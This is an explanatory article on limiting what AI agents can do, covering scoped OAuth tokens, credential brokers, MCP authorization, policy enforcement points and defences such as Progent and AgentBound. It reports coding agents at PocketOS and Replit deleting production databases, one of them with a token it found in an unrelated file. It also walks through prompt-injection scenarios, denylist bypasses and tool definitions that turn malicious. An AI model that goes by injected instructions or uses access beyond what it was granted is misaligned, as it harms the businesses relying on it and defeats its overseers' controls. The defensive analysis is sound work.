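An access token often travels as a JSON Web Token, a signed string that looks like gibberish but that anyone can decode. The decoded contents of Maria's might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "iat": 1791194400,
  "exp": 1791195000,
  "jti": "token-5c81",
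  "session_id": "session-7f3a",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "order_refund",
      "actions": ["create"],
      "identifier": "1187",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "40.00" }
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the harness's public key)" }
}
```

| Field | What it contains | How the refund service uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server that signed the token | Accepts only servers it trusts |
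| `sub`, `act` | Maria, and the agent acting for her | Applies the limits of both |
| `aud` | The refund service's address | Rejects tokens meant for other services |
| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Rejects the token after 600 seconds |
| `jti` | An identifier for this token | Writes it in the log in place of the token |
| `session_id` | An identifier for this run of the agent | Links the refund to the run's other actions |
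| `authorization_details` | The permitted operation, order and amount | Compares them with the request |
| `cnf` | The fingerprint of a key | Checks that the caller holds the key |

The shop defined the `session_id` field itself. Every token the agent obtains during this run, including the one for the email service, would contain the same value.

The order and amount can be included because of Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396. An ordinary scope is a short string such as `refunds`, with no place for an order number or an amount. The extension adds the `authorization_details` field, a list of structured permissions that a client can request wherever OAuth accepts a scope. Each permission has a type. The standard supplies a few common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`, and whoever defines the type can add others, as the shop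 did with `max_amount`. An authorization server must refuse a request that contains a type it doesn't support.

Suppose the model reads the hidden line and proposes refunding €400 on order 2040. The harness attaches a token that is genuine and still valid, but the refund service refuses the request because it exceeds the permitted amount and has the wrong order number. An older service that checks only the signature, the audience and the expiry time would issue the refund, so another component has to compare the request with the limits before the request reaches that service.

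Someone also has to set the right limits. Maria gave her instructions in ordinary language. If the model reads the customer's message before turning those instructions into an order number and an amount, the hidden line in the message can influence the result. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover how to do it. It would be safer to set the limits from Maria's words alone, show her the order number and amount, and only then fetch the message.

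Even a correct `max_amount` can leave a gap. If the refund service applies it to each request separately and keeps no running total, the agent could refund €40 several times in ten minutes. The email needs another token, whose structured permission could restrict the recipient to the customer on order 1187. Structured limits work well for amounts and identifiers but much less well for anything the agent writes, because no field could ensure that the email is true or polite.

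### Tokens that need a key

The token's `cnf` field binds it to a particular private key, so a caller must also prove possession of that key to use the token. Without this field, it would be a bearer token, which anyone with a copy could use.

One way to provide that proof is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449. The harness creates a pair of keys and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private one. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the harness sends the token and a signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier. The refund service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot sign a new statement.

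Mutual TLS can also bind a token to the agent. The authorization server puts the fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token, and the refund service checks that the caller's connection uses that certificate. The TLS connection also protects the whole request from alteration, but only as far as the first proxy that terminates it.

DPoP leaves more of the request unprotected. According to Silverlock, the signed statement covers the method and target address but not the request body, query parameters or tool call arguments. The order number and amount are normally in the body, so the statement sent with a €40 refund on order 1187 contains nothing to distinguish that request from a €400 refund on order 2040. The problem is worse for agent tools because one address often serves many tools, and the tool's name is also in the body.

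Outsiders usually cannot exploit the gap, because ordinary encryption protects the body in transit. The risk is that something in a proxy or in the harness itself alters the request after it is checked and before it is sent. Silverlock proposes that the harness freeze the complete request, check the frozen copy and send that copy unchanged. A company can also sign more of the request. The workload profile of HTTP Message Signatures that Kasselman and colleagues recommend requires a signature over a digest of the body, so the refund service would detect it if a proxy changed €40 to €400. But the harness signs whatever request it sends, so if the model proposes €400 and no earlier check stops it, the service receives a correctly signed request for €400.

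Binding a token to a key also helps less if a thief can take both, since they may be in the same machine's memory. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in hardware that will not release them, where such hardware exists, but their draft doesn't require it.

### Ninety days against ten minutes

A thief can use a leaked credential until it expires or somebody cancels it. A 90-day key lasts 12,960 times as long as a ten-minute token. If leaks are equally likely at any point in a credential's life, the thief has on average 45 days before the key expires, or five minutes before the token does.

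Most companies would notice a thief paying out refunds within 45 days. Suppose he makes one refund a minute, each for Maria's limit of €500, and the company cancels the credential a day after the leak.

| Leaked credential | Time available to the thief | Most he can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key that nobody cancels | 129,600 minutes | €64,800,000 |
| 90-day key, cancelled after a day | 1,440 minutes | €720,000 |
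| Ten-minute token with the same permissions | 10 minutes | €5,000 |
| Ten-minute token for €40 on order 1187 | 10 minutes | €40, if the service keeps a total |

The first figure is unrealistic, since the shop's account would be empty long before the loss reached it. In the last two rows, shortening the credential's life reduces the loss from €720,000 to €5,000, and narrowing its permissions reduces it further to €40. Narrow permissions matter even more if the thief is quick. At one refund a second, he could make 600 in ten minutes and pay out €300,000 with the broader token, but only €40 with the narrower one. A thief may also be able to copy a database in less than ten minutes, before the credential expires.

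These figures also assume a single leak. An agent that ran without a break for 90 days would use 12,960 ten-minute tokens, and if each were as likely to leak as the one long-lived key, the total expected exposure would be the same. The advantage of short lifetimes depends on how credentials leak. Many end up in log files, backups, support tickets and forgotten folders, where somebody finds them weeks later, after a ten-minute token would have expired. Short lifetimes do far less against an intruder who is still inside the system that receives the tokens, because the intruder can take each new one as it arrives.

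### The tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where many businesses keep customer records. The breach did not result from any error by the agent.

Salesloft said in a statement, included in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that attackers got into its account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' integrations. Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at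 least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use of a stolen token. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. A ten-minute access token would have expired long before the revocation, but a thief who also held a working refresh token could have kept getting new ones. Some authorization servers also require the client to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token, but an intruder in the client's own cloud environment may be able to do that too. The credentials used to renew short-lived access tokens therefore need equally careful handling.

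Narrow permissions limited the damage in one part of the attack. The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues state that the tokens reached only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

The attackers mostly wanted more credentials. Larsen and colleagues found them searching the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Cloudflare searched its stolen data and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but replaced them all. Customer records can contain working credentials because people paste keys into support requests, and a key that lasts for months still works when a thief reads the ticket.

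### Keeping credentials away from the model

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues bars the language model from accessing any credentials, to protect against prompt injection. The harness can keep a token from the model by adding it after the model proposes a tool call. But if a tool runs commands or reads files, the model can still obtain any secret that the tool can reach, whether it is in a configuration file, an environment variable or an error message.

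A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. The harness sends the broker a refund request without a token, along with proof of which session the request comes from. The broker checks that this session may call the refund service, adds the token, forwards the request and returns the result. If the broker runs on another machine or under another operating-system account, the agent's tools can't read its memory or files.

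Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems of this kind. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent any credential it could reuse. SUDP is stricter, because the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. Maria's agent could make any refund its session allows under MiniScope, but only the refund she had approved under SUDP.

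A broker prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. For example, a model can propose refunding €400 on order 2040 without seeing a token, because the broker supplies one. If the session's permissions cover any refund up to €500, the broker makes the call and the shop loses €400, even though the token was never exposed. The broker still limits the harm to what the calls it permits can do before the session ends.

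### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses, found a credential that nobody meant it to use. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the company's systems for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

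The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single call that deleted the production database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning its customers had no records of who had booked which car.

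Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's service carried out the request as it would any other authenticated request. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back.

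Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, though he conceded that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software gone wrong, reported that Railway's narrowest token covered a single environment but could do anything within it, which partly supports both accounts. A token for changing domains in production could therefore also delete production data, and Crane could not create one limited to domains.

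A short token lifetime would have been a simpler protection than a broker. If the token had expired ten minutes after Crane changed a domain, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. A broker would have helped only if it had held the only copy of the token. PocketOS left a copy on a disk that the agent could read, so the agent did not need to request access.

A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that the service now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it. Railway also recommends that agents connect through a server that issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab adds that an agent cannot go rogue because this server offers a fixed set of tools, but that claims too much. The fixed set blocks the operations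 it leaves out, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Railway's recommended server and many other tools that agents call use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so the protocol's token rules affect many agents. In September, WorkOS (2026), which sells login and identity software, described the revision of 28 July 2026 as current.

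Suppose the shop offers its refund tool through an MCP server, a program that makes tools available to agents over the protocol. In OAuth's terms, the MCP server is the resource server, and the part of the harness that connects to it is the client. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a first connection step by step. The harness calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call, and its reply points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The harness contacts one of them, Maria logs in and approves the access, and the harness receives a token. It then repeats the call with the token.

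The revision's main protection is audience binding. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules, the harness must name the target MCP server each time it requests access, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for a different recipient. Without this rule, a malicious server that received Maria's token could replay it at another server that trusts the same login system. The rule works only if the authorization server puts the audience in the token, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says some authorization servers may not support this. WorkOS notes that clients have had to name the server since June 2025 and that many implementations still omit it.

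An MCP server also must not pass on a token it receives. If the shop's MCP server calls the payment company to make a refund, it has to obtain a separate token from the payment company's authorization server. Otherwise every server in a chain would hold a credential that works at the next one. However, the rules do not require the second token to identify Maria, so a server could use one general credential for every user, and the payment company would again see a shared account. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a token exchange, which can produce a second token that still identifies her.

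If an agent attempts something its token doesn't permit, the MCP server should refuse and list the scopes the operation needs. The harness can then ask the authorization server for a new token with more scope, which is called step-up authorization. Maria's agent might start with permission to read orders and request `refunds` only when it needs to pay one. This is better than granting everything at the start. But each new request also includes the scopes the harness requested earlier, so permissions accumulate during the session, and a hidden instruction can trigger a request as easily as a genuine need can. Dissanayaka observes that the procedure still depends on a person clicking to approve, and that OAuth can show a grant is valid without showing that the agent should have requested it. Silverlock would refuse any request for added scope that exceeds the limits set at dispatch.

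Accounts differ on how much the July revision changed. Dissanayaka calls it a decisive hardening of the protocol's security. Her best example is that a client must now check which authorization server sent a reply if the reply includes that information. This prevents an attacker who runs one authorization server from obtaining codes meant for another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and finds no fundamentally new idea among them, since the main parts were already in earlier versions. One of the six explains how clients can request refresh tokens for long-running tasks. This is useful for an agent that works overnight, but it also creates more of the kind of credentials that thieves took from Drift.

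Companies can also use an optional extension called enterprise-managed authorization. Raj (2026) writes in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* that the extension dates from 18 June 2026 and lets a company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, grant access to the MCP servers it has approved. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes the underlying method. The harness presents evidence that Maria has logged in at work, receives a signed statement for the chosen server, and exchanges the statement for an access token. Maria does not have to log in again, and her employer can approve servers and cut them off in one place. However, she may never see a page that lists what her agent can reach.

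The protocol leaves much to whoever builds the server. Authorization is optional. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange data directly with the harness should skip the authorization rules and take credentials from their environment, which may mean a long-lived key like the one PocketOS had on its disk. The core rules use bearer tokens and recommend but don't require short lifetimes. Above all, as Silverlock points out, they don't define which tools a token covers or which arguments it allows. An MCP server could follow every rule in the revision and still refund €400 on order 2040, because the token was genuine and its scope was `refunds`.

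### The cost of many tokens, and services that take only static keys

Maria's task needs at least three tokens if the message store, the refund service and the email service each require their own. If a company runs 10,000 agents at once, each using three services with ten-minute tokens, its authorization server has to issue 50 tokens a second. With 90-day keys, it would issue one key about every four minutes.

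A single modern server can easily sign 50 tokens a second. Each exchange also adds a short delay before the first call to a service, but users will hardly notice it because the model takes seconds to respond. Reliability is a harder problem because automatic renewal depends on the authorization server. If that server fails, every agent in the company loses access within ten minutes. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, but it only prevents the outages that happen when somebody forgets to renew a certificate. A company might reasonably issue credentials that last an hour for reading order statuses and keep the ten-minute limit for refunds.

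People also have to define what each token may permit. Doing this for every run would cancel out most of the work the agent saves. Silverlock proposes writing one template for each kind of task, so that the number of policies grows with the number of kinds of task, not the number of sessions. The shop would still need someone who understands its refund service well enough to define a type such as `order_refund`, and likewise for every other service an agent uses.

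Many services offer only a static key. Suppose the shop sends its emails through a supplier that issues one key per customer and accepts only that key. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its own credential for another kind to reach an older system, but this works only if the service at the other end can issue a short-lived credential, and this supplier can't.

The shop can put the key in a broker. The agent then presents a ten-minute session token to the broker, and the broker attaches the key to the outgoing request. The key never reaches the model or the developer's disk, and the shop can replace it often without changing any agent. The key is still a long-lived bearer credential, so a thief who breaks into the broker gets everything it permits until someone cancels it. The supplier sees the same customer making every request and can't tell one session from another, so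 the broker has to compare each request with the session's limits before it attaches the key. Only the broker's records connect an email to Maria's session.

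## Checking each action outside the prompt

The token for Maria's session can specify order 1187 and a limit of €40, but those limits have no effect until some component checks a request against them. This component, called an enforcement point, can allow or block an action before it takes effect. It has to be ordinary software outside the model, because text in the model's input can influence what the model proposes but can't stop the harness from carrying it out.

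### Why an instruction is not a permission

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) attributes the deletion to the agent's access to the database and its confusion over empty inputs. A freeze that exists only as an instruction doesn't change the agent's credential, so the database will still carry out a deletion. If an administrator had withdrawn the agent's permission to delete, the database would have rejected the command despite the agent's confusion.

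Maria's employer could add a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it not to refund any order except the one the employee mentions. The model would then read that line and the customer's hidden line in the same input, and might follow either. Silverlock accepts that such instructions help shape behaviour, but notes that the model can propose something unsafe even without an attacker.

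Instructions do make a measurable difference. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers, describes a benchmark that measures how often agents take actions nobody requested during a harmless task. It covers 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models, in about 7,500 runs. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do, and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Such statements are worth writing, but a safeguard that depends so heavily on one sentence is a poor way to protect a company's money, and the test did not include anyone attacking the agents.

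### The steps of a check

Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to authorize each tool call when it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the run. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) proposes a design for these decisions. It extends an old computer security concept, the reference monitor, which is a component that every action must pass through. The paper also compares its checks to those in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. Kubernetes puts each request through a series of tests before the request can change anything.

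For Maria's refund, an enforcement point might work like this:

1. It receives the proposed call: the tool `issue_refund`, order 1187, €40. It verifies which session the call comes from and loads that session's policy.
2. It works out which real resource the call would affect. Two of the company's shops might both have an order 1187, and a file name may be a link to a different file.
3. It fixes the request. In Silverlock's design, the fixed copy contains the operation, the resource, the recipient, the tenant (the organisation whose data is at stake) and any other argument that affects how far the action reaches.
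4. It evaluates the policy on the fixed copy. In the procedure that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the system refuses any call that matches no rule.
5. If the policy allows the call, the enforcement point executes the fixed copy, not a new request built from the model's output. *Agent Control Protocol* also issues a single-use token as proof of approval, so that one approval can't support two refunds.
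6. It records the decision and the result.

In *Agent Control Protocol*, the system writes its signed record before the action changes anything. This record can prove that the system approved a refund but not that the refund service paid it, so the log needs another entry with the service's reply.

Many coding agents skip step 2 and rely on a denylist, a list of forbidden commands. Blocking the usual delete command achieves little if the agent can delete the same file with a short Python program. A check on the file itself would catch both. Rashidi reports on a study that collected 1,709 command denylists from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

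Working out which resource a call actually accesses requires knowledge of the application. AC4A therefore relies on each application to supply a function that converts a call into the permissions it needs. For a request to fetch calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024, the function returns permission to read January 2024. AC4A cannot verify the function's output. If the function returns only the January permission for a call that also fetches half of February, the agent gets the February events too.

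*AC4A* suggests that these functions should demand broad permissions for any call they don't recognise. But its sample calendar function infers the action from words in the call's name and treats unfamiliar names as reads. If a developer added a call named `cancel_event`, the agent would need only read permission to use it. An enforcement point that refuses by default can therefore still allow a harmful call if the function that determines the required permissions has a permissive default.

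### A policy for Maria's refund

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, is one way to write the rule. A Cedar policy specifies who may perform which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits. The simplest policy for the refund agent would be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"create_refund",
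  resource
);
```

The bare word `resource` means any order, so this policy permits refunding €400 on order 2040. Adding Maria's own limit of €500 doesn't change that. A policy for her task would be narrower:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"create_refund",
  resource == Order::"1187"
)
when {
  context.user == User::"maria" &&
  context.session == "session-7f3a" &&
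  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 4000
};
```

The policy specifies the currency because 40 Kuwaiti dinars are worth more than €100. It requires a positive amount because some payment systems might treat a negative refund as a charge. The enforcement point must take the user and session from the verified token, and the order and amount from the fixed request. If it took any of them from the model's explanation, the hidden line could influence the check too.

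The order limit and the amount limit stop different requests:

| Request | Any refund | Up to €500 | Order 1187, any amount | Any order, up to €40 | Order 1187, up to €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 on order 1187 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| €400 on order 2040 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| €400 on order 1187 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
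| €40 on order 2040 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

Either limit alone would stop the refund in the customer's message, but an attacker who guessed which limit was in place could get around it. They could ask for €40 on order 2040 if only the amount were limited, or €400 on order 1187 if only the order were. Like the limits in the token, this policy keeps no running total, so it doesn't prevent a second €40 refund on order 1187.

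Policy languages differ in what they can express. Progent's rules can compare arguments with fixed values, ranges, lists and text patterns, so the refund rule would look much like the one in Cedar. AC4A permissions combine a resource with an action, so AC4A could limit the agent to refunds on order 1187 but has no direct way to express a maximum of €40. *AC4A* gives a similar example in which checkout is permitted only below $200. A developer would have to model that checkout as a separate resource from an ordinary one.

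Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages, including Cedar, unsuited to agents because agents' behaviour changes as they work. This matters little for Maria's refund, since her request specifies the order and the amount before the agent starts. It matters more if she asks the agent to "sort out this complaint", because someone has to read the complaint before the order number can go into the policy.

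### Where to put the check

An enforcement point can block only the requests that reach it, and can judge them only on the information it has. A company can check actions in several places:

| Place | What it can check | What gets around it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool, its arguments, the session and the task | Shell commands and built-in tools that the check doesn't cover | A bug lets calls through for every agent on that harness |
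| Tool server or gateway | The arguments of calls to its tools, and the user if the token identifies one | A direct call to the service with some other credential | An outage stops every agent that depends on it, or removes the check if the gateway forwards calls anyway |
| The service's own API | The final request and the current state of the order | Direct access to the service's database | A wrong rule affects every caller, including staff |
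| Operating system and network | Files, programs and network destinations | Harmful requests to a permitted destination | A wrong rule opens a path for any program in the sandbox |

The harness has the most information about the task, and Silverlock notes that the harness can distinguish a read from an update. But an agent that can run shell commands may be able to contact a service without using the tool that the harness checks. The PocketOS agent did its damage roughly this way, using a token it found in an unrelated file.

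Shi and colleagues offer two ways to add Progent to an agent. Developers can build it into the agent as a library, which takes a few lines of code and covers the agent's built-in tools. Users who can't change the agent's code can run it as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, but calls to built-in tools don't pass through the proxy.

Refusals make these gaps more important. By default, when Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent finish a legitimate task, but it could also lead an agent that is following an injected instruction to try another way of carrying it out, perhaps one that isn't checked.

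A gateway lets a company apply the same rules to agents from several suppliers, including those whose harness it can't modify. But the gateway doesn't control what a tool does after a call is approved. As Silverlock points out, a remote MCP server has its own access to other systems. A gateway could approve a €40 refund, and a faulty or malicious server could then request a €400 refund from the payment company.

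The refund service is the best place to enforce the refund limits, if the company can change it. It's the last component before the payment, so every normal route to a refund passes through it, and it has a record of whether the shop has already refunded the order. But many companies can't make the change, because an older service may have nowhere to put limits for a single task, and an outside email supplier is unlikely to write rules for one customer's agents.

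Operating-system and network controls don't depend on how a program phrases its request. AgentBound runs each MCP server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the files and network. The server's developer lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user then approves specific directories and addresses. Bühler and colleagues tested this with a server they built to steal an SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines. Without the container, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but couldn't send it, and with file restrictions added, it couldn't read the key either.

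A network filter can often read only the destination of an encrypted request, not its contents. The €40 refund and the €400 refund go to the same address, so AgentBound would permit both. Browser agents are an exception. ceLLMate, which Zhou and Zhang describe, intercepts requests inside the browser and links actions such as purchases to the web requests that carry them out.

A company can also wrongly believe it has closed the network. AgentBound installs a server's software from a public package registry before it applies the network limits, so any code that runs during installation has an open connection. It then looks up the permitted websites' IP addresses and allows traffic to them. Many sites on large hosting networks share an address, so a rule meant for one site may open others. Anyone who relies on a sandbox to block internet access should test it by trying to connect from inside,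 using the exact settings the agent will have.

Silverlock checks actions at both the harness and the network because each place misses something, and the two checks are meant to fail independently. A request that exploits a bug in the harness should still be subject to the network's rules, and a mistake in the network settings should not give the agent a new tool. Both checks depend on the same policy system, however, so that system must fail closed, meaning that agents can do nothing while it is unavailable. An hour of delayed refunds would almost certainly cost Maria's employer less than an hour of unchecked refunds.

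### Changes between the check and the action

The facts behind a decision can change after the enforcement point approves an action but before the action happens. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose the policy lets the agent email the customer on order 1187. The enforcement point looks up the address and approves the email, but the email tool looks up the address again before sending. If an intruder in the customer's account changes the address between the two lookups, the email goes to an address the enforcement point never checked. Fixing the request so that it can't change after the check prevents this, because the fixed copy contains the address and the tool doesn't need to look it up again.

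A fixed request can still become wrong if the situation it describes changes. If a colleague refunds order 1187 by hand just after the check, the agent's approved request pays another €40, and the customer receives €80. To prevent this, the enforcement point could include the order's version number in the request, and the refund service could reject the request if the number has changed. The service would have to compare the number and record the payment in one indivisible step, because otherwise the order could change between the two.

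Similar gaps have occurred in widely used products. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Rashidi describes two flaws, both since fixed, that allowed dangerous actions before the developer confirmed that the project was trustworthy. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code, and in versions before 2.0.65 a malicious project could steal data, including the developer's Anthropic API keys.

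Tools can also change after the user approves them. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that behaves normally for three calls, then changes its description to include an instruction for the agent to read a configuration file and collect the API keys in it. An enforcement point that checks only the tool's name would treat it as the approved tool. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called ETDI, in which providers sign numbered versions of their tool definitions. The harness could then refuse a definition that differs from the approved version. The provider could still change the program behind a signed definition.

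Attempts to close these gaps from within the agent have helped only modestly. Rashidi cites TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in which agents may act on outdated information. Its developers rewrote prompts, monitored whether the information had changed, and fused tools so that a check and the action that depends on it run together. Together, these changes reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Another study found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's decision to click and the click itself.

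### How limits get lost between the policy and the credential

An agent can exceed its limits even when every component works as its developer intended. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and delivers a message to Bob.

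They express the requirement as a condition on sets:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

`P` is the approved policy, and `⟦P⟧` is the set of effects it allows. `M(P)` is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy, and `E(M(P))` is the set of effects those controls let through. A policy may refer to orders while the refund service receives web requests, so `α` translates the effects in `E(M(P))` into the policy's terms. The condition requires the approved policy to allow every effect that the controls let through.

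For Maria's task, `⟦P⟧` contains refunds of up to €40 on order 1187. If the only control is a token with the scope `refunds`, then `E(M(P))` contains refunds of any amount on any order, including a €400 refund on order 2040. The €400 refund is outside `⟦P⟧`, so the system violates the condition even if the agent never attempts it.

The token doesn't have to contain every limit, because the controls only have to meet the condition together. Let `T` be the set of refunds the token permits and `G` the set the gateway permits. If every request passes through the gateway, the agent can make only the refunds in both sets, `T ∩ G`. A broad token is then acceptable as long as the gateway enforces the limits on order and amount. If the agent can also send the token directly to the refund service, it can make any refund in `T`, including those the gateway would block.

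The translation `α` is easy to get wrong. Suppose the gateway's developer assumes that the refund service measures amounts in cents and sets the limit for Maria's task to 4,000. If the service measures them in euros, the gateway will approve a request for 4,000 and the customer will receive €4,000. Testing the gateway's rule alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the rule correctly compares two numbers.

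A system can meet the condition without being useful, for example by refusing every refund, so a company must also test that ordinary tasks still work. Zhou and Zhang explain that software can verify the condition automatically only if the policy and tool descriptions use a sufficiently simple logical language, the translation includes every resource that a call could affect, and the agent has no way around the controls.

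One proposal is to describe each tool with an effect contract, which lists what the tool may read, change and send, and to whom. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the policy before a call. The check may block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and it may miss a violation if the contract omits real effects. Somebody also has to update the contract when the tool's effects change. For example, an email tool could start sending copies to an outside analytics company while keeping the same name and arguments, and the old contract would no longer describe it.

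### Tests of Progent, AC4A and AgentBound

Progent, AC4A and AgentBound check different things, and their developers tested them in different ways:

| | Progent | AC4A | AgentBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tool calls and their arguments | API calls and parts of web pages | An MCP server's use of files, settings and the network |
| Tests | Two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB | A game and a flight-booking task | 14 malicious servers from public collections, and one custom-built server |
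| Models | GPT-4o in the main tests | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, only to write permission lists |
| Attack success | AgentDojo: 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it. ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with it | Not measured | Nine attacks blocked |
| Task completion | Little change, according to its developers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Overhead | No figure | No figure | Under 1 millisecond per operation, and 89 to 433 milliseconds at start-up |

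AgentDojo gives an agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, and hides hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. In the Progent tests, a language model wrote a policy from the user's request and proposed changes as the agent learned more. An automated solver compared each proposal with the current policy. A proposal that permits no new calls is a narrowing, and Progent applies it at once. In Maria's task, reducing the limit from €40 to €25 would be a narrowing, while adding order 2040 would be an expansion, which normally needs approval.

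For the results in the table, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Keeping the first policy fixed for the whole run led to a higher attack success rate on AgentDojo, 2.5%. When the policy could change, only 6% of the changes were expansions, and the rest made it stricter as the agent worked. When a person with good security knowledge reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

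The model also makes a large difference. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on an agent running GPT-4o but only 6.8% of the time on one running Claude Sonnet 4, which Progent reduced to 0.5%. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero, probably because the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

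The AC4A tests show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does, because the researchers deliberately triggered the requests it should block. In the flight-booking task, an agent with permission to read a calendar for June could not read July or add an event in June. Nor could it book a particular flight or read the user's card details until the user granted each permission. The same permissions applied when the agent used a browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent received it. AC4A leaves any page element without a rule visible, so a redesigned page could expose something that an old rule used to cover.

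AgentBound needs a list of permissions for every server, and Bühler and colleagues had language models write lists for 296 popular MCP servers. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, about three-quarters of whom never replied. They report that 80.9% of the lists were accurate, but this figure is based on only 17 acceptances and four rejections. A comparison with lists that the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers is stronger evidence, since the two sets matched on 787 of 816 individual permissions.

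These results can't establish which system is safer. In Rashidi's review, none of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two kinds of defence on a shared benchmark. The tests also use attacks chosen by researchers, whereas the denylist study shows how badly deployed rules can perform against a systematic search for weaknesses. Shi and colleagues did try attacks designed specifically against Progent, including text that told the policy-writing model to allow every tool, and found only a marginal increase in attack success.

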